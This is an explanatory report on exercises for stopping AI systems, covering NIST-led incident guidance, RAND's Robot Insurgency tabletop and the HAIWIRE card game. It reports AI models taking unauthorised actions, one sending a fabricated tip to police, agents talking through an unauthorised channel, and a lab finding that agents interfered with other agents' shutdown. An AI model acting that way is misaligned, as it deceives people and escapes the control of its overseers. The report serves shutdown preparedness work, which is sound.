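# Tabletop and roleplay exercises for stopping an AI system, and whether they make people ready

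## What are people practising when they rehearse stopping an AI system?

Governments, AI developers and research institutes hold exercises in which people work through an invented AI emergency and decide whether to halt the system behind it. For example, an AI agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) might break into another company's computers. Halting the system involves six steps: noticing that something is wrong, judging whether it is serious, finding someone with the authority to order a stop, giving the order, confirming that the system has stopped, and deciding when it may restart.

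### The six steps

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is the closest thing to an official description of how to stop an AI system. It is a voluntary guide from NIST (the US standards institute), the National Security Agency and CISA (the federal cyber-defence agency). ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI.) The guide sorts ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices address what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set.

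Such an incident can take a long time to notice. An executive of the security firm Mitiga writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the AI developer Anthropic took 72 days to detect a fabricated tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police.

Somebody then has to judge how severe the incident is. The worst case is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining it is very costly or impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the October 2026 guide recommends severity scoring, but a score helps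 only if people have agreed beforehand at which score they will stop the system. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations may also stop too much, suspending whole systems unnecessarily because they cannot tell how far an AI incident reaches.

The third step is to find who holds stop authority, the recognised right of a named person to order a halt without further approval. There may be no such person. When a company runs an agent inside software it bought, IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* leaves open whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer may stop it. For a September 2026 paper called *The Law of Stop*, Oren Perez collected 1,400 AI incidents and analysed 1,213 of them. According to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, about 80% of the analysed incidents had no usable stop, and in four out of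 five of those cases the missing element was legal, not technical. The figures rest on one author's classification, and a collection of incidents probably leaves out many cases that somebody stopped early. Still, they suggest that looking for the right person is a real part of stopping a system.

Even a quick order to stop an AI system may come too late. Participants at a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The October guide recommends cutting off the offending agent automatically and then, depending on severity, suspending the training or testing of similar agents, according to the summary in *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* by the French technology site Clubic. Deciding whether to suspend that work still calls for judgement.

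Confirming that a stop worked includes checking on actions the agent had already started. If an agent sends a payment instruction to another system before someone stops it, the payment may still go through, as Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* points out, so somebody has to find out whether it is pending, complete or still possible to cancel. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, before a restart operators should establish that the monitors, the logs, the list of permitted network destinations and the shutdown mechanism all work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk.

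### Pausing, shutting down, and the trouble with many agents

A pause is a halt to an AI system's training, testing or use that can later be lifted. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic halted some training environments in the summer of 2026 after its models took unauthorised actions. The company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, the sealed-off computers in which it runs models.

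A shutdown goes further than a pause by ending the system's running processes and removing its access to tools, networks and accounts. It doesn't have to destroy anything. Under the October guide, operators would preserve the model's weights, the file that holds what the model has learned, as far as investigators need them. The same model can therefore run again, so someone still has to decide whether to restart it, as they would after a pause. The distinction matters in an exercise because a participant who says "we'd pause it" leaves unclear whether the agent's passwords still work.

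Ending an ordinary program's process on one computer generally ends its activity, but an AI agent's work can continue after its process ends. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains that an agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. The agent's actions take effect through those accounts. It may have passed part of its task to a second agent, left a change waiting in another company's queue, or obtained a login that stays valid after its process ends. To stop twenty agents with twenty accounts, an operator needs to have a complete list of the accounts, revoke each one, and check every service the agents touched. If one account is missing from the list, work can continue there.

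People who handle computer incidents have begun to say much the same. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at the NIST workshop thought isolating a single machine may not contain an agent with access to many services. In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised that operators may have to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models, according to Gulf News. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommended a more modest precaution, telling IT Brew that operators should give each agent workload its own identity so that they can revoke its access separately.

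Agents can also influence one another. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately exchanged messages through an unauthorised board. In a laboratory study of 17 AI models, Amelie Knecht and colleagues found that an agent interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. This finding is a reason to rehearse with the whole group of agents running, though Financial Express cautions that it does not show that today's systems would resist a real shutdown.

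### Talking it through, playing a part, doing it

American emergency managers classify exercises under the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP). *Exercise Descriptions*, a course page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, describes the program's two families of exercises. A facilitator or presenter usually leads discussion-based exercises, which include seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games. Participants in operations-based exercises, which include drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises, actually react to the scenario, for instance by making calls or mobilising staff and equipment. The doctrine comes from disaster response, but exercises for stopping an AI system can easily be classified the same way, by whether participants describe an action or carry it out.

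A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants say what they would do as an invented emergency unfolds, without touching a real system. In the basic version, the scenario stays fixed and the group works through a list of problems. In a more advanced version, the facilitator develops the scenario with injects, which are new pieces of information such as a written message or a simulated phone call. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024), a review of cybersecurity and IT training, describes the format as practice in communication, coordination and collaboration, while technical skills need other training.

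In a roleplay exercise, participants speak and make decisions in assigned roles, such as a minister or a head of security. HSEEP has no separate category for roleplay, and the line between roleplay and tabletop exercises is loose. *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (Hays and White, 2024) calls corporate security tabletops "role-playing simulations" and lists the usual roles, including an incident commander, a legal adviser, a communications officer and a senior leader. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, has a 60-minute roleplay called HAIWIRE about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. Google's engineers have an older roleplay for ordinary computer failures, called Wheel of Misfortune, which a team can run by re-creating a past incident, according to O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)*.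 Assigned roles give participants reasons to disagree, since someone playing the head of sales, for example, could lose customers if the system goes down.

In a live drill, people carry out the actions on real or replica systems. The version for AI agents is the stand-down drill, which checks whether agents told to stop have lost their access and ceased all activity. Tsipursky proposes one for a broadband company in an opinion column, *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, but gives no results from trying it. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, with a notice to a supplier pending and an account update in the queue. Halfway through, the company withdraws permission. Someone then checks, without relying on the dashboard, whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer worked, the delegated tasks ended and the logs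 recorded what happened.

What each kind of exercise can practise follows largely from these definitions.

| Step | Tabletop exercise | Roleplay exercise | Live drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Barely: the facilitator announces the trouble | A little, if the warning sits among routine messages | Yes, if the alarm has to come through the working monitors |
| Judge | Yes, on facts that the facilitator supplies | Yes, with colleagues who disagree | Only if participants do not know the fault beforehand |
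| Find stop authority | On paper | Among the people in the room | Yes, by reaching the actual holder |
| Give the order | In words | In words, to someone who may object | Yes |
| Confirm | Participants can only list what to check | Participants can only list what to check | Yes |
| Restart | Participants can agree on conditions | Participants can argue over conditions | Participants can test whether the conditions hold |

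A live drill is not always better than a roleplay. Under HSEEP, a drill usually covers a single function, and a stand-down drill may begin after somebody has already decided to stop. It would then skip the argument about whether to stop, which a roleplay is good at producing. The effort required also matters, and FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises* shows the planning and training commitment rising from seminars to full-scale exercises.

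### Three things that "ready" can mean

After any of these exercises, a participant may feel prepared. She may also know what to do, including whom to call and which signs count as serious. But she may still be unable to stop the system, because that also depends on other people and on equipment. The duty officer has to answer, and the revocation has to work before the damage spreads. Operational readiness is the demonstrated ability of people, procedures and equipment together to stop a system within the time needed. A questionnaire after the exercise usually measures self-reported readiness, which is how prepared people say they feel. A security chief could be confident, recite the procedure correctly, and still fail because the procedure names an account that the engineers have since replaced.

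Scoring readiness does not remove the problem. Hays and White propose a preparedness score for security teams, P = (S + K + R + C + A + E) / P_max, which adds ratings for skills, knowledge, resources, cohesion, adaptability and experience. Their worked example rates each from 1 to 10, so the maximum is 60. A hypothetical team that has run one system for years gets 50/60, or 0.83, and a team new to its software gets 28/60, or 0.47. None of the six ratings measures how a team performed in an incident. Because the formula adds the ratings, high ones can also offset a very low one. A team with full marks on five ratings and the lowest mark for tools and resources would score 51/60, or 0.85, which is higher than the experienced team's score, even if it had no means of revoking an agent's access.

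People who evaluate training have an older way of distinguishing such things. In November 1959 Donald Kirkpatrick began publishing four articles built on the words reaction, learning, behaviour and results. He did not call these levels, according to *The Kirkpatrick Four Levels* (Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick, 2009), but that is now the common name for them.

Reaction is what trainees thought and felt about the training. After a shutdown exercise, an engineer might write on a form that the day was useful and left her calmer. Learning is a measurable gain in knowledge or skill. A week later, she might be given a new scenario and correctly name who has stop authority. UNITAR's *Kirkpatrick Model* defines behaviour as whether people apply the training on the job or perform better because of it. Here the engineer would see a suspicious data transfer on an ordinary night shift and order the pause.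 Results are the effects on the organisation or its surroundings. In this example, the result would be that the agents stopped before they reached anyone else's systems.

Most people would class feeling prepared as a reaction, but later versions of the scheme count confidence as part of learning, so an organiser could report a gain in "learning" from a confidence question alone. The upper two levels are hard to observe because real emergencies are rare, and a year without one doesn't show whether the engineer would have acted.

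### The question, and how little direct evidence there is

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study comparing how well people stop an AI system with and without rehearsal. It is therefore unclear whether participants who leave an exercise feeling calmer or better prepared would stop a real system in time. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers hold regular training exercises, and participants at the NIST workshop discussed tabletop exercises on agent failures. Both sources draw on people who know the problem, but neither measures the effect of exercises.

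There is little research on tabletop exercises in cybersecurity, the closest field. Vykopal and colleagues began with 140 papers and found 14 that met their criteria. Only three dealt with assessing the participants. Six discussed evaluating the exercise itself, but none of those reported a specific qualitative or quantitative research method for doing so. The search covered computing and engineering papers up to July 2023, so it missed work in healthcare and anything more recent.

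Most of the evidence on how rehearsal affects people comes from medicine, aviation, driving and disaster response. It can help explain how people behave under pressure, which probably applies at least partly to an AI emergency. It is much less useful for confirming that an AI system has stopped, when the system may still be acting through somebody else's computers.

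## How does such an exercise run, from scenario to report?

An exercise about stopping an AI system may take only an hour or two, but planning starts weeks or months earlier. Hays and White repeat CISA's advice to allow at least three months to plan a corporate security tabletop, and they put the price of an outside firm at $30,000 to $50,000. For smaller exercises, the Australian government's *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026) recommends starting two weeks ahead and allowing 60 minutes per exercise. It lets any staff member facilitate, regardless of seniority or expertise.

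The steps are much the same whatever the exercise costs. The organiser sets an objective, chooses a scenario, assigns roles, writes the injects and briefs the participants. The group plays through the scenario, then talks over what happened in a debrief. Afterwards, someone writes an after-action report on what the exercise showed and what should change, and someone has to make those changes. Most published experience with these steps comes from cybersecurity and IT. It probably carries over well to running a discussion about AI agents, because the participants do the same kind of thing.

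### Setting the objective

The objective comes first because it determines what observers should write down. If it is to "find out whether the night shift can name the person with stop authority within ten minutes", observers know to record the name given and the time taken. A broad objective such as "practise our response to an AI incident" gives them nothing specific to look for.

Vague objectives appear in serious exercises too. CISA's page on its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists exploring "information sharing opportunities" among the main objectives. In *Thoughts*, a blog post on the exercise, Lucas called it valuable and well run but thought information sharing was too broad a problem. Many pairs of people might share many kinds of information, so he wanted to start from what each party was missing. "Coordination"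 would be an equally weak objective for a shutdown exercise.

Only one of the 14 papers that Vykopal and colleagues reviewed offered a structured way to turn objectives into something observers can score. In that method, organisers decide before the exercise what behaviour would show that participants had met each subgoal. Observers then rate timeliness, accuracy, relevance, completeness and cost-effectiveness as the group takes in the situation, interprets it, decides and acts. Few organisers seem to do this, but even those running a small exercise could decide in advance what behaviour to look for.

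### Choosing a scenario, and a kind of failure

Participants normally don't know the scenario in advance. According to one of the reviewed papers, tabletop problems are too tidy because the designer makes them manageable during planning, whereas real emergencies often have no obvious solution. This is a particular danger in exercises about stopping an AI system, because participants have nothing to judge if the first inject makes it plain that the agent has gone wrong. An organiser who runs several exercises should probably make the alarm false in one of them, or participants will learn that the right answer is always to stop. Writing varied scenarios takes time, and the Center for Internet Security (CIS, 2025) suggests that understaffed state and local governments use generative AI to draft theirs.

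The organiser also has to decide what kind of failure participants will face. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides recoverable loss-of-control incidents into two types. In an accidental incident, people lose control without any system trying to escape it, for example because many agents are interacting faster than people can supervise them. In an adversarial incident, an AI system intentionally undermines human control and adapts to people's responses.

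For accidental incidents he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic interventions that people install beforehand and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading this way during a crash, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when a reading leaves the safe range. Breaking the connection between the systems ends the runaway process. In adversarial incidents, people need to escalate by first isolating a particular system, then disrupting networks, then shutting down infrastructure, with a more senior person authorising each step. They keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because an adversary may be waiting for them to relax.

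Circuit-breakers and escalation call for different practice. A circuit-breaker leaves people little to decide while it trips, so discussing that moment in an exercise is mostly wasted time. It is more useful for participants to discuss the threshold beforehand and the reset afterwards, and for engineers to test the breaker itself. Escalation depends on human decisions at every step. Gruetzemacher proposes that the harm justifying a given level of containment should be roughly proportional to the harm the containment would cause. Applying that rule means comparing two uncertain harms under time pressure, so practice in making and authorising such decisions matters most for adversarial incidents.

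The exercise also depends on the scale of the incident. Gruetzemacher writes about catastrophes, and even his lowest severity class covers measures up to disrupting a whole data centre. The next class involves networks and computing across many sites, and the highest involves shutting down critical infrastructure such as power, with harm to perhaps billions of people. A company rehearsing a problem with its own agents would work at or below the bottom of this scale, so it would need a different exercise from the one ministers need.

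In a real incident, people may not know which type they have. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that telling them apart during detection is very important and that his framework doesn't cover it. Brennen (2026) warns in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, so she wants every system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment. A good scenario would therefore leave the cause open. Participants who assume an accident and reset quickly may hand access back to an adversary.

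Past incidents don't settle how to divide the practice time. Brennen reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional, by which she means that no attacker was involved. This is not the same as being accidental in Gruetzemacher's sense. Brennen's examples include "unauthorized decisions", so an AI system that defied its operators by itself could count as unintentional. The count also ends before companies were running large numbers of agents.

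### Roles, injects and the briefing

The roles should follow from the objective. If the exercise is meant to test who orders a shutdown, it needs the person who is meant to have that authority, someone who would have to carry out the order and someone with a reason to delay it. People can play their own jobs or other people's. RAND, for example, has participants play members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, with a simulated National Security Advisor leading the discussion. Playing a lawyer may help an engineer understand a lawyer's worries, but it won't show how the company's own lawyer would act.

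Each inject should make the group decide something that bears on the objective. The facilitator should withhold some information until a participant asks for it. In the exercises that Hays and White describe, a participant might say she would check the last 48 hours of firewall logs, and the facilitator then tells her what she would find. If nobody thinks to check, a planned part of the scenario goes unplayed, which is also a finding. In an exercise about agents, the facilitator might withhold the fact that one agent had passed part of its task to another.

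Facilitating takes some skill. One paper in the review by Vykopal and colleagues sorted facilitators' errors into commission and omission, roughly doing the wrong thing and failing to do the right one. Hinting that the agents are dangerous is an error of commission, because the facilitator makes a judgement that the group should make itself. If the facilitator instead never helps a stuck group, it may not reach the second half of the exercise. Anyone can read the injects aloud, but handling the group well is harder than the Australian advice might suggest.

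CoSN (2025), an American association for school technology leaders, describes ways to make an exercise livelier, such as cards that add new twists and a leaderboard with points for quick action, good documentation or teamwork. Points for speed seem unwise when the decision is whether to stop a system, because they would penalise a participant who takes time to ask what the alarm is based on.

In the briefing, participants learn their roles, the rules and what they may assume. *Test your scenario facilitator guide* has them read the government's essential AI practices first and describes the session as "guided discussion, not technical problem-solving". The facilitator should also tell participants not to touch any real system, since an engineer absorbed in the exercise could revoke a working account.

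Published exercises in IT and security had between 20 and 108 trainees and lasted from several hours to a few days. The organisers give people more information than they can comfortably handle, to imitate the stress of an emergency. CoSN recommends having a scribe record decisions, gaps, questions and surprises while the group talks. Hays and White add that facilitators may time the steps and note whether the team is discussing the incident over a channel the attacker has compromised. A team dealing with AI agents could make the same mistake by planning the shutdown in a chat system that the agents can read.

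### HAIWIRE, a deck of cards

An organiser who doesn't want to write a scenario can use HAIWIRE, whose card version is free and open-source. IQT Labs' *HAIWIRE*, from In-Q-Tel's research arm, contains 20 incident cards and 40 inject cards. A player reads out an incident, such as a medical algorithm giving deadly recommendations around the world, and the group has about two minutes to agree on a response. The group then draws two, three or four injects, depending on the colour of the incident card, and revises its plan after each. According to IQT Labs' *HAIWIRE Short Play Rules*, a ten-sided die then determines what happens:

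- On 1 to 7, the response fails and the inject remains a problem.
- On 8 or 9, it partly succeeds and the group discards the inject.
- On 10, it succeeds completely and the group moves to a new incident.

One incident takes 12 to 15 minutes in the longer version of the game, in which the die is optional.

The die is realistic in that good plans do fail for reasons outside a team's control, and the group then has to keep going. But it makes the outcome useless as feedback, because a group that cuts off the medical algorithm at once and a group that issues a press release both fail seven times in ten. The odds are also slightly perverse, because graver incidents have more injects, which means more rolls and a better chance of complete success. The chance of rolling at least one 10 over *n* injects is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which gives 19% for the mildest incidents, with two injects, and 34% for the gravest,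 with four. These figures leave out four lucky cards that end an incident outright.

Groups of five or more can get better feedback by adding an optional role, the Conscience of the Community. This player reflects on how well the group addressed, mitigated and prevented harm.

A larger gap for practising a shutdown is that no card in the deck makes the group decide whether to stop the system or establish who may order a shutdown. An organiser could write such cards in an afternoon. Most of the existing injects concern lawsuits, boycotts, resignations and bad press, but a few would fit a shutdown exercise. In one, most log entries from around the time of the incident have vanished, and in another the best engineers can't find the cause. Organisers also have a newer free option, a roleplay that uses an AI-themed expansion of the security card game Backdoors and Breaches. The maintainers of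 the AIRCTL Project offered to teach it at a SeaGL conference session, *Learn practical skills TODAY to prepare for AI Incident Response* (2025).

### When a language model plays the people

Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, ran HAIWIRE without human players. Their software, Snow Globe, lets language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) play any role in a discussion game. For HAIWIRE, one model stood in for the whole group and finished in under a minute, while people may need twenty minutes or more.

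Speed is useful for testing a scenario before anyone plays it. In a separate game about two fictional countries, Hogan and Brennen ran each combination of leaders 20 times. Armed conflict broke out in one run when both leaders were told to avoid war at all costs, and in 14 when both put other national interests first. They warn against trusting the exact rates, but an organiser could still use repeated runs to check whether a shutdown scenario always ends the same way.

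Most obviously, no person has practised anything, and Hogan and Brennen themselves say the chief benefit of human play is its educational value for the humans. Disagreement between players is lost too. In their sample game, a company's chess robot has broken a seven-year-old's finger. The model's answer has six headings, including an apology, an investigation and a recall if the investigation finds a fault, but it doesn't take the robot out of use in the meantime. There is no colleague to object, and since the model writes as "we", nobody can tell who would have had the authority to stop the robot.

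Giving several models different personalities helps to some extent. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025), in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, were surprised at how alike their "personalized" assistants behaved in a trial. A small model also kept favouring negotiation when its assigned character called for something else, though a larger one did so less. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably play a stubborn engineer more convincingly, but it still couldn't show whether this company's operations manager hesitates to interrupt a customer's job.

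Keeping at least one human in the game avoids the worst of this. Hays and White had ChatGPT run an exercise and play the absent communications and personnel staff, and they suggest that a single engineer could do a small exercise like this every week. She would still make the decisions herself, though without colleagues to argue with.

### A constructed example: 300 coding agents

In this invented example, a software company that runs 300 coding agents holds an exercise. Eight staff take part: an incident lead, two engineers, a security analyst, an operations manager, an account manager, a lawyer and a communications officer. They have two hours, including the debrief. The objective is to find out who orders a shutdown and how long after the first warning they give the order.

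| Minute | Entry in the scribe's record | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A monitor flags an agent's contact with an outside host | Facilitator |
| 12 | An engineer calls it a false alarm | Participant |
| 25 | The account manager raises a customer deadline | Participant |
| 31 | The team orders a shutdown | Participants |
| 40 | 14 agents are still active | Facilitator |
| 52 | All agents have stopped | Facilitator |
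| 60 | The operations manager asks to restart | Participant |

The group took 31 minutes to get from the warning to the order. Twelve minutes passed before anyone gave a verdict on the alarm, and another 19 before the group overruled that verdict. The facilitator supplied no new facts in between, so something in the discussion must have changed people's minds. The security analyst may have doubted the engineer from the start and kept quiet, or the group may have spent the time going sensibly through the evidence. The times alone can't show which explanation is right, so a scribe should also write down the reasons people give.

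The clearest finding is in the entry for minute 31, where the scribe wrote that "the team" ordered the shutdown, without naming anyone with the authority to stop the system. Eight people in a meeting can drift into agreement without any one of them making the decision, which an engineer alone on a night shift can't do. Vykopal and colleagues suggest having trainees perform simulated actions, such as contacting another team, instead of describing what they would do. In that format, somebody would have had to send the shutdown order, and the scribe could have recorded their name.

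The request at minute 60 also shows a gap. Eight minutes after hearing that the agents had stopped, a manager asked for them to be restarted, although the cause of the contact was still unknown and the group had agreed on no conditions for a restart. Such a request might be reasonable after a circuit-breaker has interrupted a harmless fault, but nobody had established that this was a harmless fault.

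The 31 minutes are evidence about this discussion, but they are a poor forecast of a real delay. It could be longer, because everybody in the exercise was already in the room and nobody had to wake the incident lead or find a deputy. It could also be shorter, because people in a meeting may talk for longer than they would during a live alarm.

The facilitator, however, made up the 14 agents that were still active. The script could have left none active, or 140, without changing how good the company's real controls are. Someone could easily write in the after-action report that 95% of agents stopped within nine minutes, or that a full shutdown took 21 minutes. Both figures follow correctly from the record, but they are calculated from an invented scenario and don't measure the real controls.

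The inject can show how people reacted to it, including whether anyone asked which 14 agents were involved or which accounts they were using, and whether anyone asked at minute 52 how the company knew that all of them had stopped. If participants accepted the facilitator's word that the agents had stopped, they might accept a green light on a dashboard as readily.

### From the record to a correction

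The debrief should follow immediately. CoSN suggests asking whether roles were clear and whether the response matched the plan, and in this case the answers would come from minutes 31 and 60. Vykopal and colleagues found that participants do most of their explicit learning at this stage, when they reflect on their decisions or hear the hidden parts of the scenario. Instructors do the detailed assessment by hand, so trainees may wait days or weeks for feedback, which makes the exercise less effective. Preparing an exercise by hand also takes so much effort that little is left for assessing it. An organiser can avoid part of the problem by showing the scribe's timeline on a screen before anyone leaves and saving the polished report for later.

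The report should separate what participants did from what the facilitator told them. For the fictional company, it might state that the group took 31 minutes to order a shutdown, that no single person gave the order, and that nobody had set conditions for a restart. It would list the time needed to stop 300 agents as unknown.

Each correction then needs an owner, a date and a way to check it. The company might give stop authority to the incident lead, with the security analyst as deputy, and check the change by running the scenario again while the lead is on leave. On a larger scale, CISA used its AI exercises to develop a playbook for handling AI security incidents, and AI companies and infrastructure operators tested a draft in the second exercise. The unknown stopping time needs a different check, a stand-down drill.

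## Which AI emergencies have been played out in public exercises, and what did they show?

Apart from AI developers' internal rehearsals, most known exercises about AI emergencies ask participants to play the people running a country or an AI company, such as cabinet members, intelligence chiefs or the leaders of rival developers. Unlike most research on training, this evidence is specifically about AI, but it consists of what people said and chose in a discussion. It applies best to governments working out what they would need to stop an AI system, and much less to the engineers who would have to revoke accounts.

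### Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public account of an exercise about AI agents that nobody controls. RAND ran the same two-hour scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with a different group each time. Participants did not have to prepare. They played members of the Principals Committee, the US president's senior national security officials. RAND asked for "light roleplay", so players spoke for the interests of their post without imitating anyone who had held it.

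In the first of two turns, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. An expert briefs the players, who then discuss how the president should respond and how to prevent another attack.

The second turn is set a week later, when investigators have established that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks around the world and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The players have to advise the president again.

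Fifty people took part across the four runs:

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

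Only the fourth group consisted entirely of current or former officials. About two-thirds of all participants were analysts, and the third group had just one current or former official among its 12 people. Smith and colleagues write as though every group included a former principal, but by their own count the third had none. When they report that all four groups agreed on something, they are including one group made up mostly of junior analysts.

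### What the players wanted to unplug

All four groups wanted to shut down cyber-physical systems (machines that software controls, such as robots or water pumps) that the agents might have infected, but they doubted that the United States could do this on a wide scale. They asked which systems were the riskiest and whether anyone could shut those down selectively. To do that, the government would need to know which machines are in use around the country and have the cooperation of the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. The machines might also need an off switch and a way to run by hand. Participants thought the government's current ability to do any of this was poor.

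The players discussed two kinds of unplugging: switching off machines the agents already controlled, so that they stopped hurting people, and taking healthy infrastructure offline before the agents reached it. Participants didn't know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. That list is too coarse to identify which control system to disconnect within a sector such as energy. Switching off a hijacked delivery robot does little harm, but disconnecting a working water system could leave a city without water. The players asked for estimates of the social and economic damage their emergency measures would do, but had none.

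Neither kind of unplugging stops the agents, which could keep running in data centres elsewhere. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the agents but was unsure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They were pessimistic partly because of the exercise's design. The agents had already spread around the world before the players learned they existed, so nobody had the chance to stop them while they were still on one company's computers.

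Even a well-chosen shutdown order might not get through. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government would need another trusted way to reach companies and allies. Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, because an infected machine might ignore a software command. In two runs, players looking back at what the country could have done earlier also discussed the security and civil rights problems of putting such switches in many products. For example, a switch that lets the government turn off every delivery robot would be an attractive target for an attacker.

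The players' other advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If rogue agents had launched it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. A government can hardly do both at once, so the players asked for faster ways to trace an attack.

They also identified steps worth taking whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps are probably the most useful result for anyone planning a shutdown. Some containment can begin before anyone knows the cause, which partly eases the difficulty that Gruetzemacher's framework leaves open, where responders can't yet tell whether they face an accident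 or an adversary.

Participants lacked a plan that tied these steps together. They wanted a way to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, and they thought the United States had neither a plan for this nor the means to carry it out. In every run, at least some participants wanted AI development to continue during the attack because they expected to need AI for defence. A national plan for stopping AI systems would therefore have to settle which ones keep running and who can vouch for them.

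### How much the agreement is worth

Four groups with different members all doubted that a wide shutdown would work, which is some reason to take the doubt seriously. The scenario itself introduced the idea of a shutdown. It has the government considering a shutdown of digital systems in the first turn, and simulated staff present courses of action for the players to discuss. But the doubts about whether a shutdown would work seem to have come from the participants.

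It is also hard to know how many people held each view, because Smith and colleagues usually write that participants in all exercises, or in two of them, said something. That could mean two people in a group or all of them. RAND made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion.

More importantly, nobody tested whether the doubt was justified. The players had no way to ask a power company how long it would take to disconnect its control systems, and an engineer there might know that it is easier or harder than a former deputy secretary imagines. The finding is good evidence that experienced people don't know how a wide shutdown would work, but fairly weak evidence that one would fail.

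RAND plans further runs in which players might quickly learn who or what was behind the attack, or get a ready-made playbook to criticise. Comparing those runs with the first four could suggest whether having a playbook changes what people recommend, although the players would also be different.

### Agreeing that there is an emergency

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which the emergency was less clear at the start than in Robot Insurgency, where the scenario's 26 deaths let players agree that something terrible was happening. RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, developed the exercise to help senior officials deal with AI risks in practical terms. They ran it in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 officials playing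 cabinet members each time. In the story, criminals use an AI model called FlowGPT to launch large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government has publicly backed and funded the company that built the model.

Participants spent time debating what they were facing that they could have spent responding to it. Afterwards they wanted agreed thresholds for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, which Somani and colleagues also found missing from emergency planning. They had no independent way to assess how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that their own policy had failed and damaging a national asset. A cabinet in that position has good reasons to decide that the attacks are still a routine problem.

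One remedy that came out of the discussions was for governments to ask developers for information as a condition of funding them or buying from them. That seems sensible, but a government would have to do it well before the crisis.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran an even more ambiguous exercise at a symposium in Washington in April 2025, described in *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). Participants played American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors including China. They received unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Then came signs of foreign interference, vulnerabilities in infrastructure, and hints that China might have achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term that often means AI able to do any intellectual task a human can. The organisers wanted participants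 to practise judging incomplete information and coordinating across agencies. They do not report what the players decided about the company or whether anyone tried to stop its system.

The institute concluded that existing ways of responding to crises may not cope with the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. Peter Huang, who attended, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and he doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. RAND's players were saying similar things at about the same time. But both exercises drew heavily on people who work on national security policy, so they may have overlooked the same things, and there may have been a manual that Huang hadn't seen. The October 2026 guide from NIST and the security agencies has since given organisations that train AI something like a manual, though it would be of limited help to a cabinet choosing which parts of the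 power grid to disconnect.

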